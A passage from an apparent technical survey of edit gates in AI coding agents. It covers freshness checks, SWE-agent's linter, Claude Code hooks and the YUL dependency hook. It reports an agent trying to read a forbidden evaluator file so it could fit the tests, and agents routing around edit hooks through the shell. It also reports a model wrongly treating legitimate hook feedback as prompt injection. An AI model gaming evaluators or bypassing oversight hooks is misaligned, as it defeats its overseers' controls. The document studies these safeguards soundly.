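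Line hashes did worse in Python with all three models and made little consistent difference elsewhere. Each task is worth five points, so most of these differences are only one or two tasks. nwyin also points out that Bölük's agents received error reports from a language server, which may have affected the formats differently.

Both experiments show how easily models can express an edit in each format. They don't measure how well line hashes work as a gate, because nothing else changed the files while the agents were working. A test of the gate would have to change lines between the read and the edit and count how many outdated edits each format let through.

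### When the user changes the code mid-task

A freshness test can make an agent reread a file, but the agent must then decide what to do about the change. Tan and colleagues studied this decision with SWE-Touch, a benchmark in which a simulated user makes plausible but deliberately wrong edits to the code while the agent is working on it.

Three models first attempted each task. A separate agent then wrote a small edit, seven lines long on average, near the code that those models had read or changed. The edit had to fail the task's tests on its own and prevent the correct solution from passing or applying cleanly. When the agent under test reached the affected lines, the benchmark applied the edit and sent a message in which the user vouched for it. The benchmark could do this up to three times per task, and the user became more insistent each time.

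The main experiment covered nine models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per condition. On average, the resolve rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, whereas Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In a control experiment with seven of the models, the user's edit was a correct first step towards the solution, and the average fell by only 0.1 points. The same models lost an average of 7.2 points with the wrong edits, so the interruption itself did not cause the drop.

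Tan and colleagues also examined 526 runs in which the model failed a task after the user's edit but had solved the same task without it. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected behaviour. Another 5.5% failed because of changes elsewhere in the code. GPT 5.5 assigned these categories, and two separate calls agreed on 93.9% of the runs.

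Models that revised or removed the user's edit more often tended to have smaller drops in resolve rate. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.80 between a model's revision rate and the change in its resolve rate. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the edit in 79.3% of its failed runs, while MiniMax M2.5, whose resolve rate fell 9.5 points, did so in 15.4%. The correlation is based on nine data points, and the revision rates come only from failed runs, of which the best models had few. It also doesn't show that making a model revise more would improve its results. In a separate sample of 90 runs, the agent opposed the user's last edit in 64, and 18 of those still failed.

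The agents in SWE-Touch worked entirely through the shell, so no edit gate could refuse their edits. However, SWE-Touch did compare how four of the models performed when the benchmark made the wrong edit silently and when the user's message came with it. GLM 5.1 lost 4.0 points without the message and 1.5 with it, but the other three models did slightly worse with the message. The comparison comes from a single run, and the user defended the edit in the message as well as announcing it. A neutral error such as "file has changed, read it again" might work better, but SWE-Touch did not include one.

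An agent that always undid outside changes would handle SWE-Touch's wrong edits well, but the same habit would cause trouble in most real projects because users often have good reasons for their changes. Claude Opus 4.8 typically removed the faulty code with `git checkout` or `git stash`. Running `git checkout` on a file restores the version in Git and discards any other uncommitted changes to that file. Because it is a shell command, it also bypasses the edit tool's freshness test.

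## Discarding edits that break the syntax

A model can quote the old text correctly and still supply new text that breaks the program, for example by leaving out a closing bracket. A syntax gate is meant to reject such edits.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a gate into SWE-agent that discards edits with syntax errors. They added it because models often got stuck editing the same few lines repeatedly, usually because an earlier edit had introduced a syntax error, such as wrong indentation or an extra parenthesis.

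### SWE-agent's edit command

SWE-agent's original edit command replaces a range of lines. The agent opens a file in a viewer that shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, then gives the first and last line numbers and the replacement text. The model doesn't quote the old text, so the harness can't check it against the file. But a range that is off by one often cuts a statement in half, which a linter can detect.

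The command works as follows:

1. The harness applies the edit to the file on disk.
2. If the file is a Python file, the harness runs the linter flake8 on all of it, with only eight error codes selected.
3. If flake8 prints nothing, the edit stays, and the viewer shows the updated lines.
4. If flake8 prints an error, the harness restores the old version and returns an error message to the model.

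The harness writes each edit to disk before checking it, so an edit with a syntax error briefly leaves the file broken. A development server that reloads whenever a file changes could pick up the broken version. Checking a temporary copy instead would avoid this.

The eight codes cover more than syntax:

| Code | What flake8 has found | Can Python still load the file? |
|---|---|---|
| E999 | A syntax error | No |
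| E112 | A missing indented block | No |
| E113 | Unexpected indentation | No |
| F831 | The same argument twice in a function definition | No |
| E902 | A file that flake8 cannot read | Depends on the cause |
| E111 | Indentation that is not a multiple of four spaces | Yes |
| F821 | An undefined name | Yes |
| F822 | An undefined name in the module's list of public names | Yes |

Python looks up most names only when it runs the line that uses them, so a file with an undefined name loads normally and fails later, if at all.

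The error message opens with "Your proposed edit has introduced new syntax error(s)", followed by an instruction to try again and a list of the errors. Two excerpts follow, one showing how the edited lines would have looked and one showing the original lines. In an example from the paper's appendix, the model edits a function in pvlib, a library for simulating solar power systems, and drops the parameter `orientation_strategy` from the function's header. The message lists "F821 undefined name 'orientation_strategy'" twice, without line numbers, and both excerpts show only the area around the header. The model has to look further down to find where the name is still used.

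Yang and colleagues also tried shorter messages during development, and they report impressions rather than measurements. If the message omitted the type of error, the model might misdiagnose its mistake. Without the edited lines, it repeated the same command more often. Without the original lines, it had to go back to text from several turns earlier, and it sometimes based its next edit on the rejected version because that was more recent.

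### Nine tasks out of 300

Yang and colleagues tested the linter by removing it and running a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite.

| Editing interface | Resolve rate | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit command with linter | 18.0% | 54 |
| Edit command without linter | 15.0% | 45 |
| No edit command, only the shell's own tools | 10.3% | 31 |

The linter's apparent contribution is 3.0 percentage points, or nine tasks. Treating the two runs as independent samples of 300 tasks gives this standard error for the difference:

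√(0.18 × 0.82 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.030

The difference is about one standard error. If the linter had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about a third of such comparisons.

Both runs used the same tasks, so a paired test, which considers only the tasks that one version resolved and the other did not, would be more appropriate. If adding the linter gained nine tasks and lost none, the p-value would be 0.004, which is strong evidence. If it gained 25 and lost 16, the p-value would be about 0.21. Yang and colleagues found over six runs of SWE-agent that the average varied little while the outcome on individual tasks could change considerably. The second case is therefore more plausible, and the result is suggestive at best.

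The evidence for the edit command and linter together is stronger. With both, the agent resolved 23 more tasks than with the shell's own tools, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors.

The linter plausibly helped. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that the linter rejected in just over half of its runs on the full benchmark. Each task also had a budget of $4, so a model that spent many turns repairing its own syntax errors had less left for the bug. But the version without the linter had neither the refusal nor the error message, so the model may have benefited mainly from being told about its errors. In that case, the harness could have reported the errors and left the edits in place.

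### What later agents kept

SWE-agent has since moved away from line ranges. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as editing by string replacement, like OpenHands, another open-source agent. This removes one source of broken syntax, because a model that quotes the text it wants to replace can't miss its target by one line.

SWE-agent's successor, mini-swe-agent, has only a shell, so it has no edit command that could refuse an edit. According to its project description, much of SWE-agent's emphasis on tools and special interfaces is no longer needed because models have become more capable. mini-swe-agent scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. This score is not comparable with the 18.0% from 2024, because the models and the set of tasks are different, but it shows that a strong model can do well without a syntax gate.

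Weaker models may still need more help. *Lita* (2025) compares versions of a lightweight agent on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises. A version with only a terminal was competitive, and with strong models it beat the full version. Weaker models still needed explicit tools for editing and reasoning.

Fan and colleagues got more mixed results when they removed every tool but the shell. The resolve rate of Nemotron-3-550B on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.8% to 69.4%, while that of Mistral-Medium-3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4%. However, Mistral edited no files in 32.8% of its shell-only runs, compared with 1.2% of its runs with the full set of tools, and a missing syntax check can't explain why a model never edited anything.

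### Parsers, linters, compilers and type checkers

Kim and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs still refused faulty edits but narrowed the check. In their tool, the agent names the function, class or method it wants to change, such as `User.load`. The harness parses the file into a syntax tree, finds the method, and indents the new code to fit. It then makes the change in the tree and looks for syntax errors. If it finds one, it returns an error and writes nothing to disk.

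Kim and colleagues' gate uses only a parser, so it accepts undefined names. Their tool does the indenting, which leaves the gate fewer indentation errors to refuse. They report gains of 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified for most of the six models they tested, and 20.8 points for the small GPT-5-nano. These figures compare entire methods of reading and editing code, and most of GPT-5-nano's gain probably came from a drop in empty patches, from 46.6% of its runs to 7.2%.

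Stricter gates could use a compiler or a type checker, which tests whether each value is of the kind that the code expects. The table shows which mistakes each check would normally catch:

| Mistake in the edit | Parser | SWE-agent's flake8 rules | Java compiler | Python type checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a function that doesn't exist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
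| Text passed to a function that expects a number | No | No | Yes | If the code declares its types |
| A timeout of 30 seconds instead of 60 | No | No | No | No |

Python's compiler is closer to a parser than to Java's compiler. It rejects a function with two parameters of the same name, but accepts a call to a function that doesn't exist.

A linter can have hundreds of rules, and many of them are unsuitable for a gate. Aider's *Linting code for LLMs with tree-sitter* (2024) includes a flake8 report with two findings. One is an undefined name, which will cause an error when the line runs. The other, F541, is an f-string with no placeholders. The string still prints correctly, so refusing an edit for F541 alone would block working code over style.

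Some of SWE-agent's own rules can have the same effect. Rule E111 requires indentation in multiples of four spaces, so a correctly indented new line can break it in a Python project that uses two. flake8 lets projects set a different width in a configuration file, but SWE-agent runs flake8 with `--isolated`, which ignores that file. The rule on undefined names causes a similar problem in programs that use Python's `gettext` module for translation. The module can make a function called `_` available everywhere without an import, and flake8 reports `_` as undefined unless the project's configuration lists it.

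SWE-agent's rules evidently suited the 12 Python packages in SWE-bench. A general-purpose agent would do better to use the project's own settings, or to enforce only rules against errors that stop the file from loading.

### When the gate refuses a correct step

Many correct changes pass through a state that a linter rejects. Suppose an agent is to make this function return parsed JSON instead of text:

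```python
def load(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The change takes two edits. The agent first replaces line 3 with `return json.loads(f.read())` and plans to add `import json` at the top next. But flake8 reports `json` as an undefined name, so SWE-agent restores the old line, even though the agent's plan was correct.

Adding the import first would have worked, because the eight flake8 rules SWE-agent uses don't include the one against unused imports. After the refusal, the agent can add the import and resubmit the rejected edit, so the change takes three calls instead of two.

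The repeated edit has a trap of its own. The new import has moved every line down by one, and a model that resubmits the edit for line 3 now replaces the line that opens the file:

```python
import json
def load(path):
        return json.loads(f.read())
        return f.read()
```

This is valid Python, so a gate with only a parser would accept it. SWE-agent discards the edit because flake8 reports that `f` is undefined. Dropping the undefined-name rule would stop SWE-agent from wrongly blocking the first edit, but it would also let this mistake through.

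Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate forces some edits into a particular order. If the model in the pvlib example had needed to remove the parameter, it would have had to remove every use of it from the function's body first, or make all the changes in a single edit. In general, an agent has to add a definition before using it and can delete the definition only after removing its last use.

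Some changes fail the check whichever edit comes first. To rename a function that the same file also calls, the agent must edit both the definition and the call, and either edit alone leaves the call using an undefined name. The agent can avoid this by adding a copy of the function under the new name, changing the call and then deleting the original, but that takes three edits. A gate that used Go's compiler would refuse both possible first steps in the JSON example, because the compiler rejects unused imports as well as undefined names.

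Checks that cover several files reject even more unfinished work. Suppose a Java method gains a required parameter, and 12 other files call it. Compiling the whole project will fail until the agent has updated all 12. A linter that checks one file at a time would accept each edit, but it would also miss a caller the agent forgot to update.

One remedy is to check several edits together. A tool can accept a list of replacements, apply them all to a copy of the file, and then run the linter once. A patch can group edits to several files in the same way. In the JSON example, the import and the call would arrive together, and flake8 would find nothing wrong. But if one replacement is faulty, the harness discards them all, and the model has to send the whole batch again.

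### Files that already contain errors

SWE-agent's original check treats every error in the file as the result of the latest edit. Yang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the benchmark's projects start with sound code, which they say they verified. Code in ordinary projects isn't always sound, and a user may ask an agent for help precisely because a file is broken.

Suppose a merge has left conflict markers in two places in a Python file. The agent repairs the first, but the second still causes a syntax error, so the gate restores the file with both conflicts. The agent can only succeed by repairing both in one edit. Kim and colleagues' published algorithm appears to have the same problem, because it checks the entire new syntax tree for errors. The release notes for SWE-agent 0.6.1 list a fix for linting that blocked edits because of existing errors.

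A harness can solve part of the problem by refusing only new errors. It runs the linter before and after the edit and compares the results:

```
old = errors before the edit, except those on replaced lines
new = errors after the edit
for each error in old that lies below the edit:
    line number += lines added - lines removed
refuse if new contains an error that is not in old
```

Adjusting the line numbers keeps the harness from counting an existing error as new. If line 40 contains an undefined name and the agent replaces lines 10 to 12 with five lines, that error moves to line 42.

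This comparison can still fail when the old file doesn't parse. flake8 needs a syntax tree to look for undefined names, so it can't find them until the agent repairs the syntax. Any it finds then will look new, and the harness will discard the repair. Merge conflicts cause similar trouble, because Python's parser stops at the first error and finds the second conflict only after the agent has repaired the first. The harness can avoid both problems by saving any edit to a file that didn't parse before the edit, and only reporting the errors that remain.

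Comparing errors does nothing for the missing `json` import, since that error really is new.

### Saving the edit and reporting the errors

Post-edit diagnostics check an edit after the harness has saved it and are only advisory, so they avoid wrong refusals. In the JSON example, Fan and colleagues' harness would save the new line and report that `json` is undefined. The agent would then add the import, and the next report would be empty. The change would take two calls, as the agent planned, and the first report would also work as a reminder if the agent forgot the import.

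A report doesn't block edits, so it can include minor findings. Fan and colleagues include unused imports in theirs, along with syntax errors and undefined names, so that the model can fix them before it uses a turn to run tests. An agent that adds an import before the code that needs it can ignore the unused-import finding, since its next edit will use the import.

The check in their harness only reads the file. A linter that also corrects errors could undo the agent's work, for example by deleting an import the agent just added for its next edit. Like a formatter, it could also make the agent's last read stale.

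Aider, whose developers described its linter in May 2024, checks each file after applying the model's edits. If it finds errors, it asks the user whether the model should fix them. If the user agrees, Aider sends the model a report of the errors and applies its corrections, repeating this for several rounds if necessary.

Aider also rewrites the linter's output for the model. flake8 gives positions as numbers, as in `app.py:23:36`, which language models handle badly, so Aider marks each faulty line and shows it with the start of the function or class that contains it. In the pvlib example, this would have shown the model where the function still used the missing parameter. Aider's developers say the format helps models make the right correction, but they give no figures.

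Long reports can hide important errors. If an old file has 40 unused imports, the harness may report all 40 after every edit, and the model has to find the one undefined name among them. Reporting only new errors helps here too.

The main weakness of only reporting a syntax error is that the model may not fix it. Every test that imports the broken file then fails, including tests unrelated to the change. The session may also end before the model fixes the file. In the SWE-agent experiments, the harness automatically submitted the existing edits when a task used up its $4 budget. With the syntax gate, Python files changed through the edit command would at least load, whereas a submission made with reports alone could contain a half-finished edit.

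As with the read gate, Fan and colleagues did not test the effect of their diagnostics separately.

### Languages without a fast checker

A check that runs after every edit has to be quick. flake8 and ruff can check one file on its own, usually in a second or two. A compiler may need the whole project and its dependencies, and a large C++ or Rust project can take minutes to build. An agent that rebuilt such a project after each of 30 edits would spend most of its time waiting for builds.

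Parsers are a lighter-weight alternative, and they exist for most languages. Aider uses tree-sitter, a parsing library with grammars for many languages, so users don't have to install a linter for each. When tree-sitter cannot parse some code, it inserts a node marked `ERROR` into the syntax tree. Aider collects the lines with these nodes and sends them to the model. Users who want stricter checks can choose their own linter for each language. The documentation's Python example checks for syntax errors, undefined names and variables used before they have a value.

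A general parser can also find errors in correct code. C programs often use macros, which the compiler expands before parsing, and tree-sitter may mark an unexpanded macro as an error. Helm, a tool for configuring servers, uses YAML files with template commands in double braces, and many of these files are not valid YAML until Helm fills them in. These false errors are a nuisance if the harness only reports them, but if it rejects edits because of them, it could block every edit to the file unless it counts only new errors.

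SWE-agent's linter and the diagnostics of Fan and colleagues cover only Python. Edits to other files go unchecked, which matters little on SWE-bench but would leave much of a typical web project unprotected. If a harness adds text to the result only when it finds a problem, a model may also mistake an unchecked edit for a valid one, because a JavaScript file with a missing bracket produces the same result as a flawless Python file. A short note that no check was available would let the model decide to run one itself, for example with `node --check`, which tests a JavaScript file's syntax without running it.

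## Scripts that run before a tool call and can block it

Pre-tool hooks let users enforce a project's editing rules with their own scripts. Many projects have rules that the harness's developers could not anticipate. For example, a team may want agents to leave generated files alone, or to read a module's tests before changing the module.

### Events, matchers and input

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events in a Claude Code session that can trigger a user's code. The main one for edit gates is `PreToolUse`, which fires after the model writes a tool call and before the harness executes it. In a settings file, the user attaches a script to the event and adds a matcher, which selects tools by name. For example, `Edit|Write` selects the tools for replacing text and writing whole files. A further condition can narrow the selection by argument, such as `Edit(*.ts)` for TypeScript files.

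When a call matches, Claude Code starts the script and sends it a JSON object on standard input, the channel through which a program receives text. For an edit to the `discount` function from the earlier example, the object would include these fields:

```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Edit",
  "tool_input": {
    "file_path": "/work/shop/src/pricing.py",
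    "old_string": "def discount(price, rate):",
    "new_string": "def discount(rate, price):"
  }
}
```

Claude Code converts every file path to an absolute path before the script checks it, so a relative path can't get around a rule about a folder. But on Windows the paths use backslashes, so a script that looks for `/src/` will never find a match and will let every edit through.

### Two ways to refuse

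A script can refuse the call through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. If the code is 2, Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model, as the tool's error, whatever the script wrote to standard error, the output channel for error messages. Before this text, Claude Code adds a prefix with the event, the tool and the script's command.

The script can instead exit with 0, which means success, and print a decision as JSON:

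```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "Read tests/test_pricing.py first."
  }
}
```

The effect is the same, and the model receives the reason. Using JSON, the script can also pass the decision to the user (`ask`), skip the usual permission prompt (`allow`), or replace the call's arguments. If several hooks disagree, a denial takes precedence. An `allow` from a hook doesn't override a permission rule that forbids the call.

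| What the script does | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing | It goes through the usual permission checks |
| Exits with 0 and prints a denial | Claude Code blocks it and gives the model the reason |
| Exits with 2 | Claude Code blocks it and gives the model the error text |
| Exits with another code and prints no JSON | It continues, and the user sees an error notice |
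| Fails to start, or prints invalid JSON and exits with 0 | It continues, and the user sees an error notice |
| Exceeds its time limit, by default ten minutes | It continues, and Claude Code discards the script's output |

The fourth row is easy to get wrong because programs conventionally use exit code 1 for failure. A script that finds a forbidden edit, prints an explanation and exits with 1 does not block the edit.

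### Example: reading the test before the edit

In the earlier example, the built-in read rule let the agent swap the parameters of `discount` even though it had not read the tests. A hook can also require the agent to read related files. The hook below blocks edits to a Python file in `src` until the agent has read the matching test file, if there is one. For example, the agent must read `tests/test_pricing.py` before it can edit `src/pricing.py`.

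The hook has to remember what the agent has read, but each event starts the script afresh, so the script keeps its own read record in a temporary file. The settings attach it to two events:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Read",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/tests_first.py"]
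      }]
    }],
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/tests_first.py"]
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

`PostToolUse` fires after a tool has succeeded, so the script records only reads that returned something:

```python
import json, sys, tempfile
from pathlib import Path

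call = json.load(sys.stdin)
path = Path(call["tool_input"]["file_path"])
reader = call["session_id"] + "-" + call.get("agent_id", "main")
record = Path(tempfile.gettempdir()) / f"reads-{reader}.txt"

if call["hook_event_name"] == "PostToolUse":     # a read has succeeded
    with record.open("a") as f:
        f.write(f"{path}\n")
    sys.exit(0)

test = path.parent.parent / "tests" / f"test_{path.name}"
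if path.parent.name != "src" or not test.exists():
    sys.exit(0)                                  # the rule doesn't apply

reads = record.read_text().splitlines() if record.exists() else []
if str(test) not in reads:
    print(f"Read {test} before you change {path.name}.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

When the agent submits its edit to `discount`, the script finds no entry for the test and exits with 2. After the prefix, the model receives this message:

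```text
Read /work/shop/tests/test_pricing.py before you change pricing.py.
```

If the model follows the message, its next two calls are:

1. `Read` with the path `/work/shop/tests/test_pricing.py`. The tool returns the text, and the script adds the path to its record. The model can now see that the test calls `discount(100, 0.2)` and expects 80.
2. `Edit` with the path `/work/shop/src/pricing.py`. The script finds the entry and exits with 0, and the call goes through the usual permission checks.

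The second call may contain the same edit. The hook only ensures that the agent has opened the test, so the model still has to notice that its change will break the test. The hook doesn't protect `invoice.py`, which also calls `discount`, because the script finds related files by name. The team could add a list of important callers for each file, but would then have to keep it up to date.

### What the example misses

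The script accepts any successful read, even of one line. The input for a `Read` call includes the requested starting line and line limit, so a stricter version could ignore partial reads.

The script also refuses some edits needlessly. If the agent printed the test with `cat`, it used the shell tool, which the `Read` matcher doesn't cover. If the user put `@` before the test's path in the prompt, Claude Code inserted the text without a tool call, so no tool hook ran. In both cases the model has the text but has to read the file again. The script may also refuse an edit if the model requests the read and the edit in a single response, because the check on the edit could run before the script has recorded the read.

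Subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a task, trigger the same hooks. The script keeps a separate record for each agent because a subagent's reads do not put the text into the main agent's context. A third hook, on the event `PostCompact`, could delete the record when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so the agent has to read the tests again.

The shell is again the largest gap, because a hook that matches only `Edit|Write` doesn't run for the `Bash` tool. Claude Code can list the files a shell command changed, but only after the command has run. This feature is in beta, and Anthropic advises against using the list to enforce a policy.

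### Before or after the call

A `PostToolUse` hook can also exit with code 2, which sends its error text to the model, but by then the file has already changed. The check is therefore advisory unless the script restores the old version.

A linter is easier to run after the edit, because the new file is then on disk. Before the edit, the script has only the old and new strings and would have to construct the resulting file itself. But a rule that protects a file from any change has to run before the edit.

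Claude Code also has a `FileChanged` event, which fires when anything changes a file on a watch list. It therefore covers changes made by shell commands and the user's editor, which a hook on `Edit|Write` misses, but it can't block the write.

### When the hook breaks

Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open, meaning that a tool call goes through if the hook's script breaks. Since version 2.1.295, users can make a hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `block`, so that the hook blocks the call if its script crashes, times out or returns invalid output.

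*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes hooks that fail open. Its system, EvoTrias, uses coding agents to write successive versions of a program and a separate evaluator to score each one. Agents must not read the evaluator's code, since they could then write programs that fit its test cases instead of solving the problem. Before each tool call, EvoTrias runs its rules in order of priority. If a rule crashes, EvoTrias logs the error and runs the remaining rules, so that a faulty rule can't disable the others.

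In one logged run, an agent tried to read `evaluator.py`, although its prompt prohibited this. The hook denied the call and returned the reason. If the hook's rule had crashed, the read would have gone to the coding agent's own permission checks, which may have allowed it. On some benchmarks, EvoTrias also protects the evaluator by running it as an isolated service.

A broken hook that fails closed can stop all work. If it blocks every `Edit` and `Write` call, the agent can't use those tools to repair the hook either, and may turn to the shell. For a rule about reading tests, failing open is probably better, because a missed read does little harm. A hook that protects credentials or an evaluator should fail closed.

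The script's language can also affect the outcome. Python exits with 1 after an unhandled error but with 2 if it can't open the script. So in the test-file example, a bug in the check would let edits through, but a mistyped path in the `PreToolUse` settings would block every edit. If only the part that records reads failed, the agent could read the test repeatedly and still get the same refusal. Users can find such mistakes by triggering a refusal on purpose before relying on a hook.

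### Hooks in other harnesses

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses plugins instead of separate scripts. According to Ai and colleagues, its `tool.execute.before` event corresponds to `PreToolUse`. A plugin blocks a call by throwing an error, and OpenCode returns the error's text to the model as the tool's result. Like Claude Code's hooks, OpenDev's receive JSON on standard input and can change a call's arguments or block it with exit code 2.

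Similar hook events can behave differently in different agents. EvoTrias runs on both Claude Code and OpenCode, and its hooks rewrite some calls to add a task number. OpenCode's event after the call still reports the original arguments, so EvoTrias has to store the number itself and look it up when the call finishes. Similarly, if one hook changes an edit, another hook that records edits could record the original version.

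### Hiding a tool instead of refusing a call

A harness can also prevent edits by leaving the edit tool off the list of tools it sends to the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* treats this as a safety layer separate from hooks. OpenDev's planning mode offers only tools that read, and each of its subagents can have a list of allowed tools. The harness then gives the subagent descriptions of only those tools.

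Hiding a tool avoids wasted calls and requires no script, which suits a subagent that only searches code. But the harness sets the tool list before the model chooses a file to change, so it can't offer `Edit` for `pricing.py` and withhold it for a generated file. A hook can check the path and the agent's earlier actions, and its refusal message can include the reason and what to do next.

Even if the edit tool is hidden, an agent can also edit files through an unrestricted shell. To prevent this, EvoTrias lets the agents that write its programs run a few shell commands, such as the one that runs the evaluator, and denies all others.

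### Correcting a call through the refusal message

A refusal message can also contain the correct value. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) uses such messages to stop agents from adding outdated versions of dependencies, the third-party packages a project relies on. A project lists its dependencies in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` for Python. Models often fill in a version from their training data, and that version may have security flaws that a later release has fixed.

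YUL runs before the agent writes to a manifest or runs a command such as `npm install react@19.3.1`. It looks up each package in the public registry for its language and blocks the call if the requested version is not the latest, if a version range excludes the latest, or if the package doesn't exist. If an agent requests numpy 1.26.4, YUL blocks the call with a message that includes the line `numpy 1.26.4 → 2.5.4`. The model can copy the new version into its next attempt, which YUL also checks.

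A hook could instead silently correct the version by replacing the call's arguments. The model would still have the old version in its context, so a later edit quoting that line would fail.

Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems. For each task, they asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency, and they ran each agent three times with YUL and three times without. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never declared the expected package.

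| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an outdated version without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| First chose an outdated version with YUL | 42 of 144 runs | 54 of 148 runs |
| Then changed to the latest release | 39 of 42 runs (93%) | 52 of 54 runs (96%) |

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a repository, accounts for 58 of the 96 outdated first choices with YUL. It has no command that adds a dependency at its latest version, so the agents wrote version tags from memory. In the other package systems, YUL's message led to the latest release in 35 of 38 runs.

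In Sharma and colleagues' results, YUL didn't always prevent outdated dependencies, although they describe it as a guarantee against them. In two of the three Opus failures, the agent declared the package in a part of a Rust manifest that YUL doesn't parse. YUL also can't reliably check manifests that are programs, such as Python's `setup.py`, because these can assemble the list of packages in any number of ways.

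The latest version isn't always the right one, either. One project had to support Java Development Kit 7, and in most runs without YUL, both agents deliberately chose an old version of Kotlin. The third Opus failure also involved a compatibility constraint. The success rates are based on the version in the manifest, not on whether the project still works, so they may include runs where YUL led an agent to choose an incompatible release.

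DeepSeek failed twice for a different reason. It treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the model reads. It flagged this possibility in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in 2 Maven runs, often because the suggested release was newer than its training data. In some of these runs, it checked the suggestion against an official source and accepted it. In one, it insisted that version 7 of a package didn't exist.

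Opus voiced no such suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two harnesses present the message. Claude Code labels it as coming from a hook, and its system prompt instructs the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode returns the same text as an error from the write tool, without mentioning YUL. The explanation is plausible, but the two agents also used different models, and no run gave DeepSeek a labelled message. Hook authors can still easily add a label by naming the script and the project's rule in the refusal text.

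## How agents respond when an edit is refused

After a refusal, the file is unchanged and the model has an error message. In the `config.yaml` example, the agent read the file and submitted a better edit, but agents also respond in less useful ways. The table shows how five responses work out under a gate that requires a full read:

| Response | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the message and try again | The edit can pass, and the model has received the current text | Measured |
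| Repeat the same call | The gate refuses it again | Measured |
| Read a line or two just to satisfy the gate | A strict gate still refuses, but a lenient one accepts the edit | Not measured |
| Rewrite the whole file from memory | The gate refuses if it also covers overwriting | Reported, not measured |
| Give up | The file stays as it was | Measured, but for other kinds of failure |

Some agents instead finish the change with another tool. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) reports such cases. Among 136 selected runs that changed an existing Python file, the edit tool had returned an error in 128, nearly always because of malformed arguments and not because a gate refused the edit.

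The best evidence that agents follow refusal messages comes from YUL, the hook against outdated dependencies. Agents corrected the version in 91 of 96 runs, but they only had to copy the new one from the message. Recovering from a read gate takes more steps, because the model has to read the file and then reconsider its edit.

No study appears to have measured how often agents read a file only to satisfy the gate. Such reads are hard to count because a log shows what an agent read but not why, and a single line may have been all it needed. There is also little evidence about agents rewriting files after a refusal. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes overwriting a file from memory as a common failure, but doesn't link it to refusals. In a Cursor forum thread, *we've accidentally deleted a large portion of the code*, a user quotes an agent that kept restoring a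 file and trying again after its edits had deleted too much. The tool had misapplied those edits instead of refusing them.

### SWE-agent's failed edits

The most detailed figures on refused edits are from 2024, when Yang and colleagues counted how often SWE-agent's syntax gate rejected edits by GPT-4 Turbo on the full SWE-bench. At least one edit failed in 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%). An attempt to edit eventually passed the linter in 90.5% of cases, whether or not the edit fixed the bug. After one failure, the chance of eventually passing fell to 57.2%, and it fell further with each additional failure.

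SWE-agent's edit success rate drops from 90.5% overall to 57.2% after one failed attempt, but this could occur even if refusals had no effect on later attempts. Hard edits fail more often than easy ones, so they make up a larger share of the edits that have already failed once. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 edits. It can never get 95 of them right, and it eventually gets the other 905 right, though 127 of those fail at the first attempt. Its overall success rate is 90.5%. Of the 222 edits that fail at the first attempt, 127 eventually succeed, so the success rate after one failure is 57.2%.

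Refusals may still do some harm, for instance by filling the context with faulty code that the model then copies. But Yang and colleagues' figures aren't enough to separate this effect from the difficulty of the edits.

The same problem affects comparisons between successful and failed runs. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 unresolved runs by cause, it attributed 23.4% to a series of failed edits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) looked at 63 tasks that SWE-agent failed and a simpler system solved. SWE-agent was more than twice as likely to make five or more edits in a row when it failed as when it succeeded. Making many edits in a row may cause a failure, but an agent may also keep editing because it is already failing.

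### Recovery in newer models

Newer models get stuck on edits less often. *RepoLaunch* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify the failed runs of several recent models and found that fewer than 4% ended in a loop of edits and errors. The paper compares this with Yang and colleagues' 23.4%. The two studies also used different tasks and classifying models, so better models may not account for the whole drop.

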